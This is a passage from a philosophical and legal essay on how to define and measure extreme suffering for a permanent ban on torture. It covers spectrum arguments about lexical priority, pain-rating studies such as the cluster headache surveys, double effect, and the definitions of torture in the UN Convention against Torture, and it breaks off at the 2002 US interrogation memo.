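Ord's other main objection is a version of the sequence, or spectrum, argument. Suppose pain is rated from 26, for the worst torture, down to 1, for the ache of a hangnail, and each step down is only just noticeable. The numbers only rank the pains and don't mean that torture is 26 times as bad. The sequence starts with one year of torture, and at each later stage the pain is one step milder and lasts twice as long. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) uses the same doubling pattern, and these are some of the stages.

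| Stage | Intensity | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 1 |
| B | 25 | 2 |
| C | 24 | 4 |
| K | 16 | 1,024 |
| U | 6 | 1,048,576 |
| Z | 1 | 33,554,432 |

Most people would rather have a year of torture (A) than two years of barely milder suffering (B), so B is worse than A. If each further step doubles the duration and slightly reduces the intensity, C is worse than B for the same reason, and so on down to Z, which is 34 million years with a hangnail. By transitivity, Z is worse than A. If so, a ban that covers A and leaves Z to ordinary law forbids the less bad of the two.

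Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the premises in a form that does not depend on doubling. The premises are that a finite number of slight steps leads from torture to a hangnail, that for any pain, however long it lasts, a slightly milder one would be worse if it lasted long enough, and that "worse than" is transitive. Anyone who thinks that no hangnail, however long it lasts, is worse than torture has to reject at least one of these.

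Rachels (1998) rejected transitivity, and Larry Temkin has argued that such cases give strong reason to doubt it. Pummer replies that the argument works without it. Two years of torture are worse than one, and if the longer pain were slightly milder but lasted enormously longer, it should still be worse than one year of torture. Each further step compares the new pain directly with that original year, so the sequence reaches the hangnail without using transitivity. It would be odd if extra time made up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare neighbouring pains with each other, but not when we compare each of them with a third.

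*Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* points out a gap in the premise about slight steps, which may mean only that for every pain there is some small reduction that extra time can outweigh. Those reductions might keep shrinking, so that the sequence never gets as far as a hangnail, just as someone who always walks half the remaining distance never arrives. Pummer closes the gap by fixing the size of a step in advance. A defender of lexical priority can then reply that no pain is just short of extreme in the required sense, because any milder pain feels very different. A comment under the blog essay against lexical views makes roughly this reply. The reply is a claim about what pain is like, and nothing in the thought experiments supports it.

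### A sharp break

The remaining option is to deny that extra time can always make up for a slight drop in intensity. According to *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022), the philosopher Justin Klocksiem does this by placing a break between discomfort and genuine pain. On his view, any genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort, even though genuine pain starts out weak and grows gradually. Vinding suggests imagining that one brain circuit produces discomfort and another produces genuine pain. The first slight activity in the second circuit would then be a small change but a new kind of change, so a break there would be less arbitrary than one at an unremarkable point on a single scale.

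Even if Klocksiem is right, his break is too low for Drafts 1, 2 and 4. A broken finger counts as genuine pain, and a ban with its threshold at genuine pain would be close to Draft 3, which covers all suffering. Vinding allows for a further break between genuine pain and unbearable suffering, but that break would need its own justification, and the circuits are only an illustration.

Any sharp break also gives enormous weight to a difference people can barely notice. If the break lies between intensities 13 and 14, it would be better to inflict 13 on a million people, or a billion, than to let one person reach 14. The essay against lexical views describes a mugger who threatens to push one victim over the line unless you inflict slightly less pain on each of a million others. However many times he adds ten more people to his demand, the view never permits you to refuse. A constraint against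 harming people would let you refuse, but giving in would still rank as the better outcome.

### Views without a sharp break

Vinding argues that lexical views do not need such a break. He relies on a result from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Value Superiority* (2015), which distinguishes a stronger and a weaker sense in which one thing can outrank another. Vinding's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020) restates the distinction for bads. One bad is strongly worse than another if a single unit of it is worse than any number of units of the other. It is weakly worse if a single unit is not enough but some larger number of units is.

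Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. Enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment, enough one-second torments are worse than a two-second one, and enough two-second torments are worse than a three-second one. No item in this series is worse than any number of the item before it, yet the last is worse than any number of the first. A huge difference in value can therefore build up through smaller steps.

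This does not remove the break from the sequence of 26 pains. Suppose that for any length of pain at one stage, some length at the next stage down is at least as bad. Then, going down the stages one by one, we could match any length of torture with a long enough hangnail pain. So if some length of torture is worse than any length of hangnail pain, there must be two neighbouring intensities where enough of the higher one is worse than any amount of the lower. In Vinding's example, this break comes between the stubbed toe and the torment, which are far apart in intensity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's own result implies that a weak break must occur somewhere even when every step is slight. A weak break is less drastic than Klocksiem's, since enough time just below it can still be worse than a brief spell just above it.

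Keeping the break weak also has a drawback. If a million stubbed toes are at least as bad as one second of torment, it is natural to conclude that three million are at least as bad as three seconds, which contradicts the example. In *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, Cato (2026) proves that this reasoning needs only completeness, transitivity and the modest condition that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good leaves the whole at least as good. Mogensen uses the same reasoning to get from ten billion tortured lives to one.

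To keep the example, Vinding has to say that how bad one second of torment is depends on the other seconds that accompany it. That seems believable within one person's torment, because the third second may break someone who could bear the first two. It is much harder to believe when three people on different planets suffer for one second each. Vinding notes that a defender may count only unbroken torment in a single person. A drafter who accepts that version has a reason to define extreme suffering by duration as well as intensity.

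He also suggests that lexical priority might come in degrees. If each of a hundred small steps in intensity makes it one per cent true that the more intense suffering is lexically worse, it is fully true that the most intense suffering is lexically worse than the mildest. This matches the uncertainty people feel about pains of similar intensity, but a court still has to decide whether a particular defendant broke the rule.

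A more modest position gives up completeness. Simon Knutsson mentions a minimal form of lexical priority, on which no amount of the lesser bad is worse than a certain amount of the greater one. On this view, no quantity of hangnails is worse than torture, though torture need not be worse than every quantity of hangnails. This is enough to answer the charge that a ban on torture forbids the lesser evil. But the view still requires that, at some point in a series of gradually milder pains, no extra duration makes a pain worse than the slightly more intense one before it. Pummer finds that only a little more plausible than a sharp break.

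Critics sometimes overstate what such views involve. Ord writes that somewhere in the sequence a slightly more intense suffering would have to be "infinitely worse". The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* answers that talk of finite and infinite multiples assumes that ordinary numbers measure badness, which is what the two sides disagree about. This is a fair reply to Ord's wording, but the argument from neighbouring pains uses only judgements about which of two pains is worse, not multiples, and every reply to it has drawbacks. The idea that extreme suffering differs in kind is coherent but too contested for a permanent rule to depend on.

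### Omelas

Stories often do more than proofs to persuade people that nothing outweighs extreme suffering. In Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a city can stay happy only if its citizens keep one child starved and filthy in a locked room. Most citizens come to accept this, but some leave for good, and many readers sympathize with those who leave.

Mogensen doubts that this sympathy reflects a judgment about whether the child's suffering outweighs the city's happiness. Leaving does the child no good, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to make the world better. It makes more sense as a refusal to share in the wrong of using the child for the city's benefit. To test this, he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness does not depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that happiness. He no longer feels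 that the citizens must give it up. But the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, discussing an earlier version of the case by William James, reports that his own reaction persists when the suffering is no longer a means to anyone's benefit.

Ord supports Mogensen's reading with a different test. He thinks a utopia built on the forced suffering of innocent people would seem wrong even if it contained less suffering overall than the society it replaced. But someone who cared only about reducing suffering would have to approve of it.

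The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's “The weight of suffering”* raises two objections to his test. First, the child's misery is horrific but falls far short of the worst possible suffering, so a defender of lexical priority could set the threshold well above it. Second, the revised case asks people to destroy a happy city, which they may oppose for reasons unrelated to whether its happiness outweighs the child's pain. A cleaner case would start with an empty world and ask whether to create both the city and a child in the worst possible agony who has no connection to it. This case involves neither using the child nor destroying a city. People who would still refuse are probably making a judgement about value, as Mayerfeld does. People who would create both but condemn the original Omelas object to what the citizens do to the child.

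### Banning torture without lexical priority

A ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering requires only the judgement that the citizens wrong the child, whether or not the city's joy exceeds her misery. Lexical priority would not always protect her, because it ranks one torture as better than five and so could allow torturing her to prevent five other tortures. Draft 1, read as a constraint, protects her without any claim about how bad torture is compared with a billion headaches.

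A ban on extreme suffering does not need a jump in value at its threshold either. Legislators set a speed limit of 50, although driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous, because drivers need a definite rule and much higher speeds kill people. A drafter could limit the ban to extreme suffering for similar reasons. Torture harms its victims enormously and rarely achieves anything worthwhile, while legislators can use ordinary law to weigh the lesser pains of surgery, sport and exams against their benefits. People whose suffering falls just below the threshold would get less protection than people just above it, as with any legal limit.

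The drafter loses the assurance that no benefit could ever justify an exception. She can still make the rule absolute, either because she thinks some ways of treating people are wrong whatever the benefit, or because she expects officials to abuse any exception. Both reasons fit Draft 1, which people can always obey by refraining from what it bans. Draft 4, however, requires people to prevent extreme suffering, which takes time and money they could spend on other things. If no good outweighs torture, that duty takes priority over all those other things. If some goods do, Draft 4 needs a limit on what it can require, which its present wording lacks.

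## Measuring where extreme suffering begins

Police can enforce a speed limit because they can measure speed, but no instrument measures how bad an experience feels. Anyone drafting a threshold for extreme suffering therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. They can ask people to rate their pain from 0 to 10, observe how the pain affects their behaviour and thinking, find out what they would give up to end it, or compare it with examples that nearly everyone accepts as extreme. These methods give the same answer for someone on fire, but not for the cluster headaches in the settlement of one million.

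### Ratings from 0 to 10

Clinicians often ask patients to rate pain from 0, for no pain, to 10, for the worst pain possible. Burish and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions*, used this scale in the International Cluster Headache Questionnaire, an internet survey of 1,604 people with the disorder. Respondents rated an attack at 9.7 on average, and 72 per cent gave it a 10. Those who had also experienced other painful conditions rated labour at 7.2 on average, pancreatitis at 7.0 and kidney stones at 6.9.

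This is better evidence than a comparison between strangers' scores, because the same person rated both the headache and the labour. It still depends on memory, and people with the worst attacks may have been more likely to answer. *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* (Parra, 2024) also covers studies in which patients recorded attacks in a diary. In one, 42 patients each recorded a typical untreated attack, with an average pain score of 9.2. In another, 57 patients recorded 500 attacks, most of them treated, with a median score of about 7. At least three quarters of those attacks scored below 9. A ban with a threshold of 9 would therefore cover cluster headaches as the survey respondents remember them, but not most of the attacks in the larger diary study.

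Parra also estimated how much time people worldwide spend in this pain. He simulated 3,036 patients, using published figures on how common the disorder is and how frequent, long and painful the attacks are. His first estimate was 13,600 person-years (years of one person's time) per year at 9 or above. He later revised some of the inputs and got 8,569 person-years, or about 3.1 million days, with bounds of 700,000 and 11 million days. If three million people have attacks in a given year, that is about 25 hours each. Lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 raises the first estimate from 13,600 to 46,200 person-years.

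A person's pain rating depends on what they imagine the worst possible pain to be. A teenager may rate a broken wrist a 9, then have a kidney stone twenty years later and decide the wrist was really a 5. Newborns and animals can't give ratings. If a prohibition depends on a score of 9, people who want its protection have a reason to report a 9.

### Whether a 10 is twice a 5

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, argue that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. The rival view is that the range is tenfold at most, or that anything beyond that is too rare to matter.

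In 2019 researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1.75 each to describe their most intense pains and pleasures. Respondents rated each experience on a slider from 0 to 10. They then wrote how many times worse their worst pain was than their second worst, and answered a matching question about pleasure. After removing likely bots, the researchers had 97 responses, of which 77 had clear and consistent answers to the main questions.

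The median ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure, and at least three quarters of respondents gave a ratio of 1.5 or more. Many of these ratios did not match the slider scores. Someone might rate two pains at 10 and 8, which implies a ratio of 1.25, and still describe the first as twice as bad. The researchers could compare the two sets of answers on pain for 65 people, 86 per cent of whom described a larger ratio than their scores implied.

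If each pain were twice as bad as the next worst, six or seven steps down would make the worst pain about a hundred times as bad as the mildest. But the survey did not ask about the lower steps. A person whose worst pain is only ten times as bad as their mildest could have a worst pain of 10 and a second worst of 5, and would truthfully answer "twice".

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal distribution or a lognormal one, which produces more extreme values. The lognormal version fitted the answers better. However, they rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the fit reflects the pattern of the answers and does not establish how wide the range is. We would also expect a few very large answers among many small ones if some people exaggerate, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

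With 77 respondents, the margin of error on a figure near 50 per cent is about 11 percentage points. A larger survey would reduce that margin but would not fill in the missing steps. The study is reasonable evidence that people squeeze their worst pains into the top of the scale, but weak evidence for a hundredfold range. The researchers describe it as a pilot and suggest that the scale may be roughly linear up to about 8, with much larger differences packed into the last two points.

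Some specialists read their scales logarithmically, so that each extra point multiplies the intensity. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. Schmidt, who rated insect stings on himself, counted ten honey bee stings as equal to one harvester ant sting, which rates one point higher on his index. For illustration, Parra multiplies intensity by about 2.7 for each point, a number he agrees is arbitrary. The table applies these rules to the ordinary 0 to 10 scale. Its last column uses the average rating for migraine in the same survey, 5.4.

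| Rule | Score at half the maximum intensity | Intensity of a 7, as a share of the maximum | Cluster headache (9.7) compared with migraine (5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.0 | 70% | 1.8 times as intense |
| Tenfold every five points (KIP) | 8.5 | 25% | 7 times |
| About 2.7-fold every point (Parra) | 9.3 | 5% | 74 times |
| Tenfold every point (Schmidt) | 9.7 | 0.1% | 20,000 times |

Suppose the drafters want to ban any pain at least half as intense as the worst possible. If they assume the scale is linear, they will set the threshold at 5. But if Parra's curve is closer to the truth, the threshold should be 9.3, and a ban starting at 5 will cover pains less than 1 per cent as intense as the worst. If they set it at 9.3 and the scale is in fact linear, the ban will leave out pains 90 per cent as intense as the worst.

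The meaning of "ten times as painful" isn't obvious. One definition uses gambles: pain A is ten times as bad as pain B for someone who would accept up to a one-in-ten chance of A to avoid the certainty of B. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy prefer to imagine slowly increasing a person's pain and counting each step she notices. A threshold doesn't require such multiples, only a ranking of pains and a recognizable point on it that drafters could describe in words.

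### What pain does to behaviour and thought

Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories* gives such a description. Researchers use it to estimate how long animals, especially farmed ones, spend at each intensity of pain. "Pain" here means any felt negative state, including hunger and fear. These are the main criteria.

| | Annoying | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine activities | Undisturbed | Somewhat disrupted | Substantially disrupted | Completely disrupted |
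| Motivated and positive behaviours, such as exploring | Unaffected | Less frequent or shorter | Not expected | Impossible |
| Ability to ignore the pain | Most of the time | For a while, with distraction | Very briefly | None |
| Demanding mental tasks | Little or no effect | Worse performance | Constant interruption | Thinking collapses |
| Sacrifices for relief | Minimal | Moderate, without extra risks | Important resources, work and safety | Anything, including life |
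| Drugs | No effect expected | Ordinary doses work | Higher doses or stronger drugs | Perhaps only anaesthesia |
| Time tolerable | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | Barely tolerable | Seconds |

A drafter could put the threshold at Welfare Footprint's "excruciating" category, whose examples include scalding and severe burns. The category relies on several signs at once, which makes it harder to fake than a numerical pain rating. It also doesn't require the sufferer to speak.

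The signs can conflict, however. Cluster headache patients pace during attacks and sometimes strike their heads against a wall, which fits the top category. But Yves, a French patient whom Parra quotes, said an attack left nothing of him except his "agitated lucidity" and the pain, so a rule that requires thinking to collapse may not cover him. Attacks also usually last between fifteen minutes and three hours, not seconds, and patients endure them because they have no choice.

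Outward behaviour can also mislead. Prey animals often hide disabling pain. Under Welfare Footprint's definition, excruciating pain cannot be concealed, but a patient who wakes during surgery while paralysed by a muscle relaxant cannot scream or move. Observers would need to know what was happening to his body to classify his pain.

### Whether simple animals can reach the upper categories

The framework bases its categories on human experience because it is the only kind we can observe directly and describe with any precision. Excruciating pain is meant to be what a human might feel under severe torture. An hour of it would be as bad for a shrimp as for a human, if a shrimp could feel it. The behavioural criteria are therefore only evidence of where an animal's state falls on a human scale. For example, pain might take over everything an earthworm does because it is the strongest signal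 a worm can have, even if a person would find it mild.

The developers distinguish a pain system's range, which is how intense pain can get, from its resolution, which is how finely the animal can tell intensities apart. An early animal could have had a narrow or wide range, with either low or high resolution. If the range was wide, animals as simple as worms might suffer terribly at either resolution. The developers think that stronger signals and finer distinctions both take energy, which gives some reason to expect modest pain in simple nervous systems. But a crude pain signal that fires at full strength might be easy to evolve.

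They leave the matter open, though one of them finds it very implausible that a shrimp's capacity is comparable to a human's. He also doubts that a mouse feels much less pain than a primate, because he thinks their brains differ mainly in the systems for cognition.

The developers propose that biologists could study how finely an animal grades its responses to harm and how much energy its pain circuits use. Finely graded responses are evidence that an animal can distinguish many levels of pain, but they don't show how bad its worst pain gets. Energy use might help to compare similar species, but nobody knows how much would correspond to agony in a worm, or even in a person. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's proposal to count noticeable steps has the same problem as graded responses, because an animal could notice a thousand steps without ever feeling more than discomfort.

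### What sufferers would give up

Welfare Footprint defines excruciating pain as pain so severe that many people choose to die rather than endure it. This test has the advantage of depending on what people would do, and it seems to put cluster headache near the top. The clinical guideline *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache* reports that the attacks drive 55 per cent of patients to consider suicide. But Van Obberghen, Fabre and Lanteri-Minet (2025) caution in *Cluster headache suicidality* that the exact level of suicidality is unknown and that its link with the severity of the disorder is an intuitive assumption.

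One difficulty is that people who consider suicide are thinking about the future as well as their present pain. In the survey by Burish and colleagues, respondents who rated an attack at 10 also scored higher on a measure of hopelessness (24.5 against 21.1). Someone might give up more to escape forty years of moderate back pain than to escape one hour of agony. A fairer test would be to fix the duration and ask people what they would give up to end the next hour of pain.

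Health economists already use hypothetical trades to value states of health. In one common system, full health scores 1 and death scores 0, so a state worse than death has a negative score. If a year of constant cluster headache scored −10, replacing it with a year of full health would be worth as much as eleven years of full health. But current methods for finding negative scores are imprecise. The Global Burden of Disease study, a major international count of ill health, avoids this problem by rating disability from 0 for full health to 1 for death, so it cannot rate any state as worse than death. It also counts only three of the more than 200 types of headache, and cluster headache is not one of them, according to *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study*.

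What people will sacrifice also depends on their values, which is a serious flaw in the test when it is used for a ban on torture. Suppose two prisoners undergo the same torture, and one gives up a friend's name while the other stays silent. The test would rate the silent prisoner's suffering as less severe, though he may just have cared more about his friend.

### Known examples and the courts

Drafters could instead list examples, such as burning someone alive, and cover anything comparably bad. Later readers would understand a list more easily than a number. But people choose examples partly for how terrible they look. According to Parra, the 25 people in the cluster headache survey who had been shot rated the pain 6.0 on average, below the 6.9 for kidney stones, though most people would probably guess that a gunshot wound hurts more.

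Courts have long compared cases in this way. In Ireland v. United Kingdom (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered five techniques that British forces had used on detainees in Northern Ireland in 1971. They made the men stand against a wall in painful positions for hours, hooded them, played continuous loud noise, and deprived them of sleep and of food and drink. The Court found this inhuman and degrading but decided, by thirteen votes to four, that it was not torture, because the suffering lacked the particular intensity and cruelty that the word implies. The European Commission of Human Rights had earlier examined the case and unanimously found torture.

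The Court treats severity as relative. Judges consider how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects and, in some cases, the victim's sex, age and health. A fixed list of acts would miss that the same blow may be worse for a frail prisoner than for a strong one. The word "torture" also attaches a special stigma to deliberate cruelty, so these judgments do not measure intensity alone.

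In Selmouni v. France (1999), the Court unanimously found that French police had tortured a man in custody by repeatedly beating him, urinating on him and threatening him with a blowlamp. It added that courts might in future classify as torture some acts they had previously called only inhuman and degrading, because protecting human rights requires an increasingly high standard. As the standard of conduct required of states rises, less suffering is needed for a finding of torture.

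Under a permanent rule, an enforcer that always applied the 1978 understanding could never correct a line that later generations found too lenient. If its makers told it to keep raising the standard, a ban on torture might gradually become a ban on rough handling. The standard can also loosen, as it did in 2002 when US government lawyers narrowed the definition of severe pain. One compromise is to let later judges add to the listed examples but never remove any. The drafters would then have to list only cases they were sure about.

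### Minds with no human anchor

All four methods rely on what people know about human pain. Researchers might be able to rank the states of an alien or digital mind from better to worse and still not know which, if any, are as bad as torture.

Among humans, we can use an experience that is probably similar for everyone, such as stubbing a toe, as a common reference point. We can't get one from choices alone. If an alien would accept up to a one-in-ten chance of A to avoid a certainty of B, we learn that A is about ten times as bad as B for the alien, but B could be like a pinprick or a burn. The pain-like signal in language models has the same problem. Even if it did represent something the models feel, a rise of 0.43 on a standardized scale has no known human equivalent.

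The strength of a signal inside a machine is no better guide to extreme suffering. A programmer can multiply every reward and penalty in a learning program by 1,000 without changing which behaviour scores best. The larger penalties wouldn't necessarily feel any worse, if they feel like anything.

Similarity to humans would be more useful evidence. If engineers copied a human brain in enough detail, they could compare its activity with brain activity in people who have burns or cluster headaches, and check whether a simulated painkiller reduced that activity. They would have much less to compare in an alien with a different evolutionary history. They could find out whether a state overrides everything else the alien wants, and whether only the alien's strongest drugs relieve it, but this would mainly show how the state ranks among the alien's own experiences.

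The Welfare Footprint developer who doubts that shrimps can suffer as humans do is still hopeful about a universal scale of suffering. He thinks a value such as −2.456 could in principle represent the same amount of suffering in a human, a fish or a fly, and that the scale could extend to digital minds and life on other planets. He calls this highly speculative.

Without such a scale, drafters might ban putting any mind into the top tenth of its own range of pain. Suppose the worst human pain measures 100 units, an earthworm's worst is 2, and some digital mind's is 10,000. The rule would protect the worm from a pain of 1.9, which a person would hardly notice, but allow inflicting 8,900 on the digital mind, 89 times the worst human pain. A ban on any state that a being would sacrifice everything to end would probably protect the digital mind better, since that mind might reach such a state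 long before the top of its range. It might also protect the worm from a pain of 1.9, and so forbid people to use worms as bait on a hook.

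## Deliberate infliction

An angler who baits a hook with a worm may hurt it, but he only needs it to wriggle, because that attracts fish. A worm that wriggled and felt nothing would suit him just as well. Draft 1 forbids only the deliberate infliction of extreme suffering, so it would not apply to him however much the worm suffered.

### Ends, means and side effects

A sadist intends pain as an end, and an interrogator who hurts a prisoner to make him talk intends it as a means. One way to tell whether someone intends a harm is to imagine everything else happening without it and check whether their plan still works. If the victim feels nothing, the sadist's plan fails, and so does the interrogator's, because a prisoner who can't feel the shocks has no reason to talk. An angler would still catch his fish if it felt nothing, so by this test he doesn't intend its pain.

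The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, gives this difference moral weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The same entry says that in traditional Catholic applications, the prohibition on using the harm as a means is absolute. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* lists four conditions that an act with a bad effect must meet. Here they are applied to a ship's surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic and must amputate a sailor's crushed leg.

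1. The end must be justified. The surgeon wants to save the sailor's life.
2. The means must be justified. Removing the leg is an acceptable way to save him, and he has agreed to it.
3. The agent must not intend the bad effect. The pain contributes nothing to the cure, and the surgeon would prevent it if he could.
4. The good must be proportionate to the bad. The sailor's life is worth an hour of agony.

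An interrogator who tortures a prisoner to find a bomb may meet the first condition. He fails the second and third because he uses the prisoner's pain as a means, so the number of people the bomb would kill is irrelevant.

Draft 1 resembles the third condition of double effect without the fourth. A surgeon who amputated a healthy leg without anaesthetic to win a bet about his speed would be acting monstrously. But the pain would not help him win, so he would not be inflicting it deliberately in the sense used here. Someone who adopts Draft 1 because of double effect therefore adopts only part of the doctrine and has to leave the rest to ordinary law.

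### Why aiming at harm might be worse

*The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979) describes a driver whose friends are badly hurt in a crash on a lonely road. He could get a car to take them to hospital by twisting a small child's arm until the child's grandmother hands over the keys. Many people feel that he should not, although a sore arm is a much smaller harm than the friends' injuries.

Nagel's explanation starts with the idea that people who have an aim adjust what they do to achieve it. If the child doesn't scream loudly enough, the driver has to twist harder, and if the pain fades he has to start again. The child's pain guides the driver's actions, and he treats it as a reason to continue when it should make him stop. The ship's surgeon never has to adjust what he does to keep his patient in pain, and he is relieved if the patient faints and stops feeling the saw.

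This describes well what is perverse about torturing someone, but mostly from the torturer's side. A critic could ask why the injured friends should suffer so that the driver's intentions stay good. In 1989, the philosopher Warren Quinn based the distinction on the victim's complaint instead. In what he called harmful direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because that involvement serves the agent's purpose. The victim can object to being treated as if he were there to be used. The child in Omelas can make this objection against the city, but the sailor cannot make it against the surgeon.

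### Whether intention affects what is permissible

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected this approach because she thought a person's intentions don't determine whether an act is permissible. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs, so he should examine his intentions. In her view, he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war.

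A similar problem arises on the ship if the only surgeon is a sadist who looks forward to the sailor's screams. His operation would be the same as a kind surgeon's, with the same chance of success. If his intention made the operation wrong, he would have to not operate and let the sailor die, which the sailor surely doesn't want.

T. M. Scanlon developed the objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguished whether an act is permissible from how well the agent decided to do it. Intention nearly always matters to the second question, but it matters to the first mainly indirectly, for example because it helps us predict what the agent will do next. A surgeon who is sadistic may saw slowly, for instance, and that would be a different and worse operation.

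A critic of double effect can still condemn torture, on the grounds that wanting information gives the interrogator no licence to hurt the prisoner. Both sides condemn the ordinary cases and disagree mainly about cases like the sadistic surgeon's. A court trying the surgeon afterwards could reasonably consider his pleasure when deciding how much to blame him. An enforcer deciding beforehand whether to stop the operation is in Thomson's position, and should look at what the surgeon is about to do to the sailor. Draft 1 would work better if it applied to acts that achieve their purpose only by causing suffering, regardless of what the agent also enjoys.

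### The problem of closeness

An interrogator who uses electric shocks makes a poor excuse when he says he wants only the answer, not the pain. Although the pain isn't his end, he needs it as a means, because the shocks work by hurting.

The excuse is harder to dismiss if he keeps the prisoner awake for six days. He may say that he wants the man too confused to keep a false story straight, and that the distress contributes nothing. The plan would work just as well if the prisoner became confused without distress, so by the test used for the angler, the distress is a side effect.

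Jonathan Bennett gave a well-known example of the same difficulty. A bomber who attacks civilians to break a country's morale needs them to seem dead until the war is over, but he doesn't strictly need them to die. Almost nobody accepts that he therefore doesn't intend to kill them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely connected to what the agent aims at that calling them unintended seems absurd, but it is difficult to say how close the connection must be.

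*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of “Closeness”* (FitzPatrick, 2006) points out that a solution matters because many people rely on the distinction to separate terrorism from some acts of war. It proposes that a harm is too close to count as merely foreseen when what the agent intends constitutes the harm and doesn't merely cause it. This deals with the bomber reasonably well, because a man's being in pieces constitutes his death. It is less helpful with the sleepless prisoner. Six days of desperate exhaustion arguably constitutes suffering, but confusion doesn't, so the answer depends on which of the two the interrogator says he intended.

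Quinn's version avoids some of this problem, because the interrogator certainly means to involve the prisoner in his plan, whatever he thinks about the distress. FitzPatrick argues that it ultimately fails. Quinn's version also widens the rule to cover anyone who uses a person in a way that harms him, even without intending the harm. A drafter might accept the wider rule if the only alternative is to let interrogators choose a convenient description of their own aims.

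### The Convention against Torture

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Convention against Torture in December 1984. Article 2 allows no exception for war or any other emergency. A government that wants to hurt prisoners without breaking the treaty therefore has to argue that what it does isn't torture as Article 1 defines it.

The pain or suffering, which may be physical or mental, must be severe. A 1975 UN declaration had also called torture an aggravated form of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Rodley (2002), in *The Definition(s) of Torture in International Law*, recounts that Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists wanted to abandon the idea that torture must be worse than other ill-treatment, while the United Kingdom wanted to keep it. The drafters dropped the word "aggravated" but otherwise left the matter open. Article 16 also requires states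 to prevent lesser cruelty by officials, but Article 3 forbids sending people to another country only if they would be in danger of torture there.

The infliction must be intentional, which excludes accidents and negligence. Holper writes in *Specific Intent and the Purposeful Narrowing of Victim Protection* that the United States was the only country dissatisfied with the word "intentionally". It proposed "deliberately and maliciously", which the other states did not adopt. When the United States ratified the treaty in 1994, it attached an understanding that an act is torture only if the agent "specifically intended" severe pain or suffering.

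Article 1 also requires a purpose, such as obtaining information or a confession, punishment, intimidation or coercion, or any reason based on discrimination. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *The Definition of Torture* (2001) records a seminar in Geneva where experts generally thought purpose a more objective test than severity, because a court can often infer it from the setting. A guard who rapes a prisoner during an interrogation may want only sexual satisfaction, but the interrogation is enough to establish the purpose. The experts unanimously opposed adding to Article 1's list, since a longer list might suggest that any purpose left out was allowed.

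The list of purposes already omits pleasure. A guard who burns a prisoner for fun intends the pain as an end in itself, but he isn't seeking information, obedience or anything else on the list. A court could say that he was also intimidating the prisoner, or that the words "such purposes as" are broad enough to include sadism. Draft 1 covers him without either argument because it has no purpose requirement.

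Under the definition, the torturer must be an official, or must act at an official's instigation or with an official's consent or acquiescence. A kidnapper who tortures his victim for ransom therefore normally falls under ordinary criminal law. Because acquiescence is enough, the definition also covers torture that an official knows about and lets continue.

Finally, Article 1 excludes pain arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions. One seminar participant recalled that Arab states had insisted on this. The experts agreed that national law alone can't make a punishment lawful under Article 1, since otherwise any state could take flogging outside the treaty by legalizing it. They were less sure what international law allows, and mentioned the death penalty and bad prison conditions as difficult cases.

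The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, has a different definition of torture as a crime against humanity.

| | 1975 declaration | 1984 Convention | 1998 Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Severe, and an aggravated form of ill-treatment | Severe | Severe |
| State of mind | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Purpose | Examples: information, punishment, intimidation | Adds coercion and discrimination | None needed |
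| Who can commit it | Officials, or others at their instigation | Adds those acting with officials' consent or acquiescence | Anyone with custody or control of the victim |
| Lawful sanctions | Excluded if consistent with UN minimum rules for prisoners | Excluded | Excluded |

All three definitions require severe suffering and intention, but they differ on purpose and on who can be a torturer. The Rome Statute is itself inconsistent about purpose, which Rodley notes is still the key element when the statute's rules treat torture as a war crime. Lawyers changed these elements twice in 23 years, so a drafter should be wary of making any one version permanent. The second paragraph of the Convention's Article 1 is a partial remedy, because it leaves room for other laws with a wider definition.

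### The 2002 memo

On 1 August 2002, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on what the law allows, sent the White House a memo about interrogation. Jay Bybee signed it and John Yoo drafted much of it. The memo interpreted the federal criminal statute against torture, which Congress had based on the Convention.

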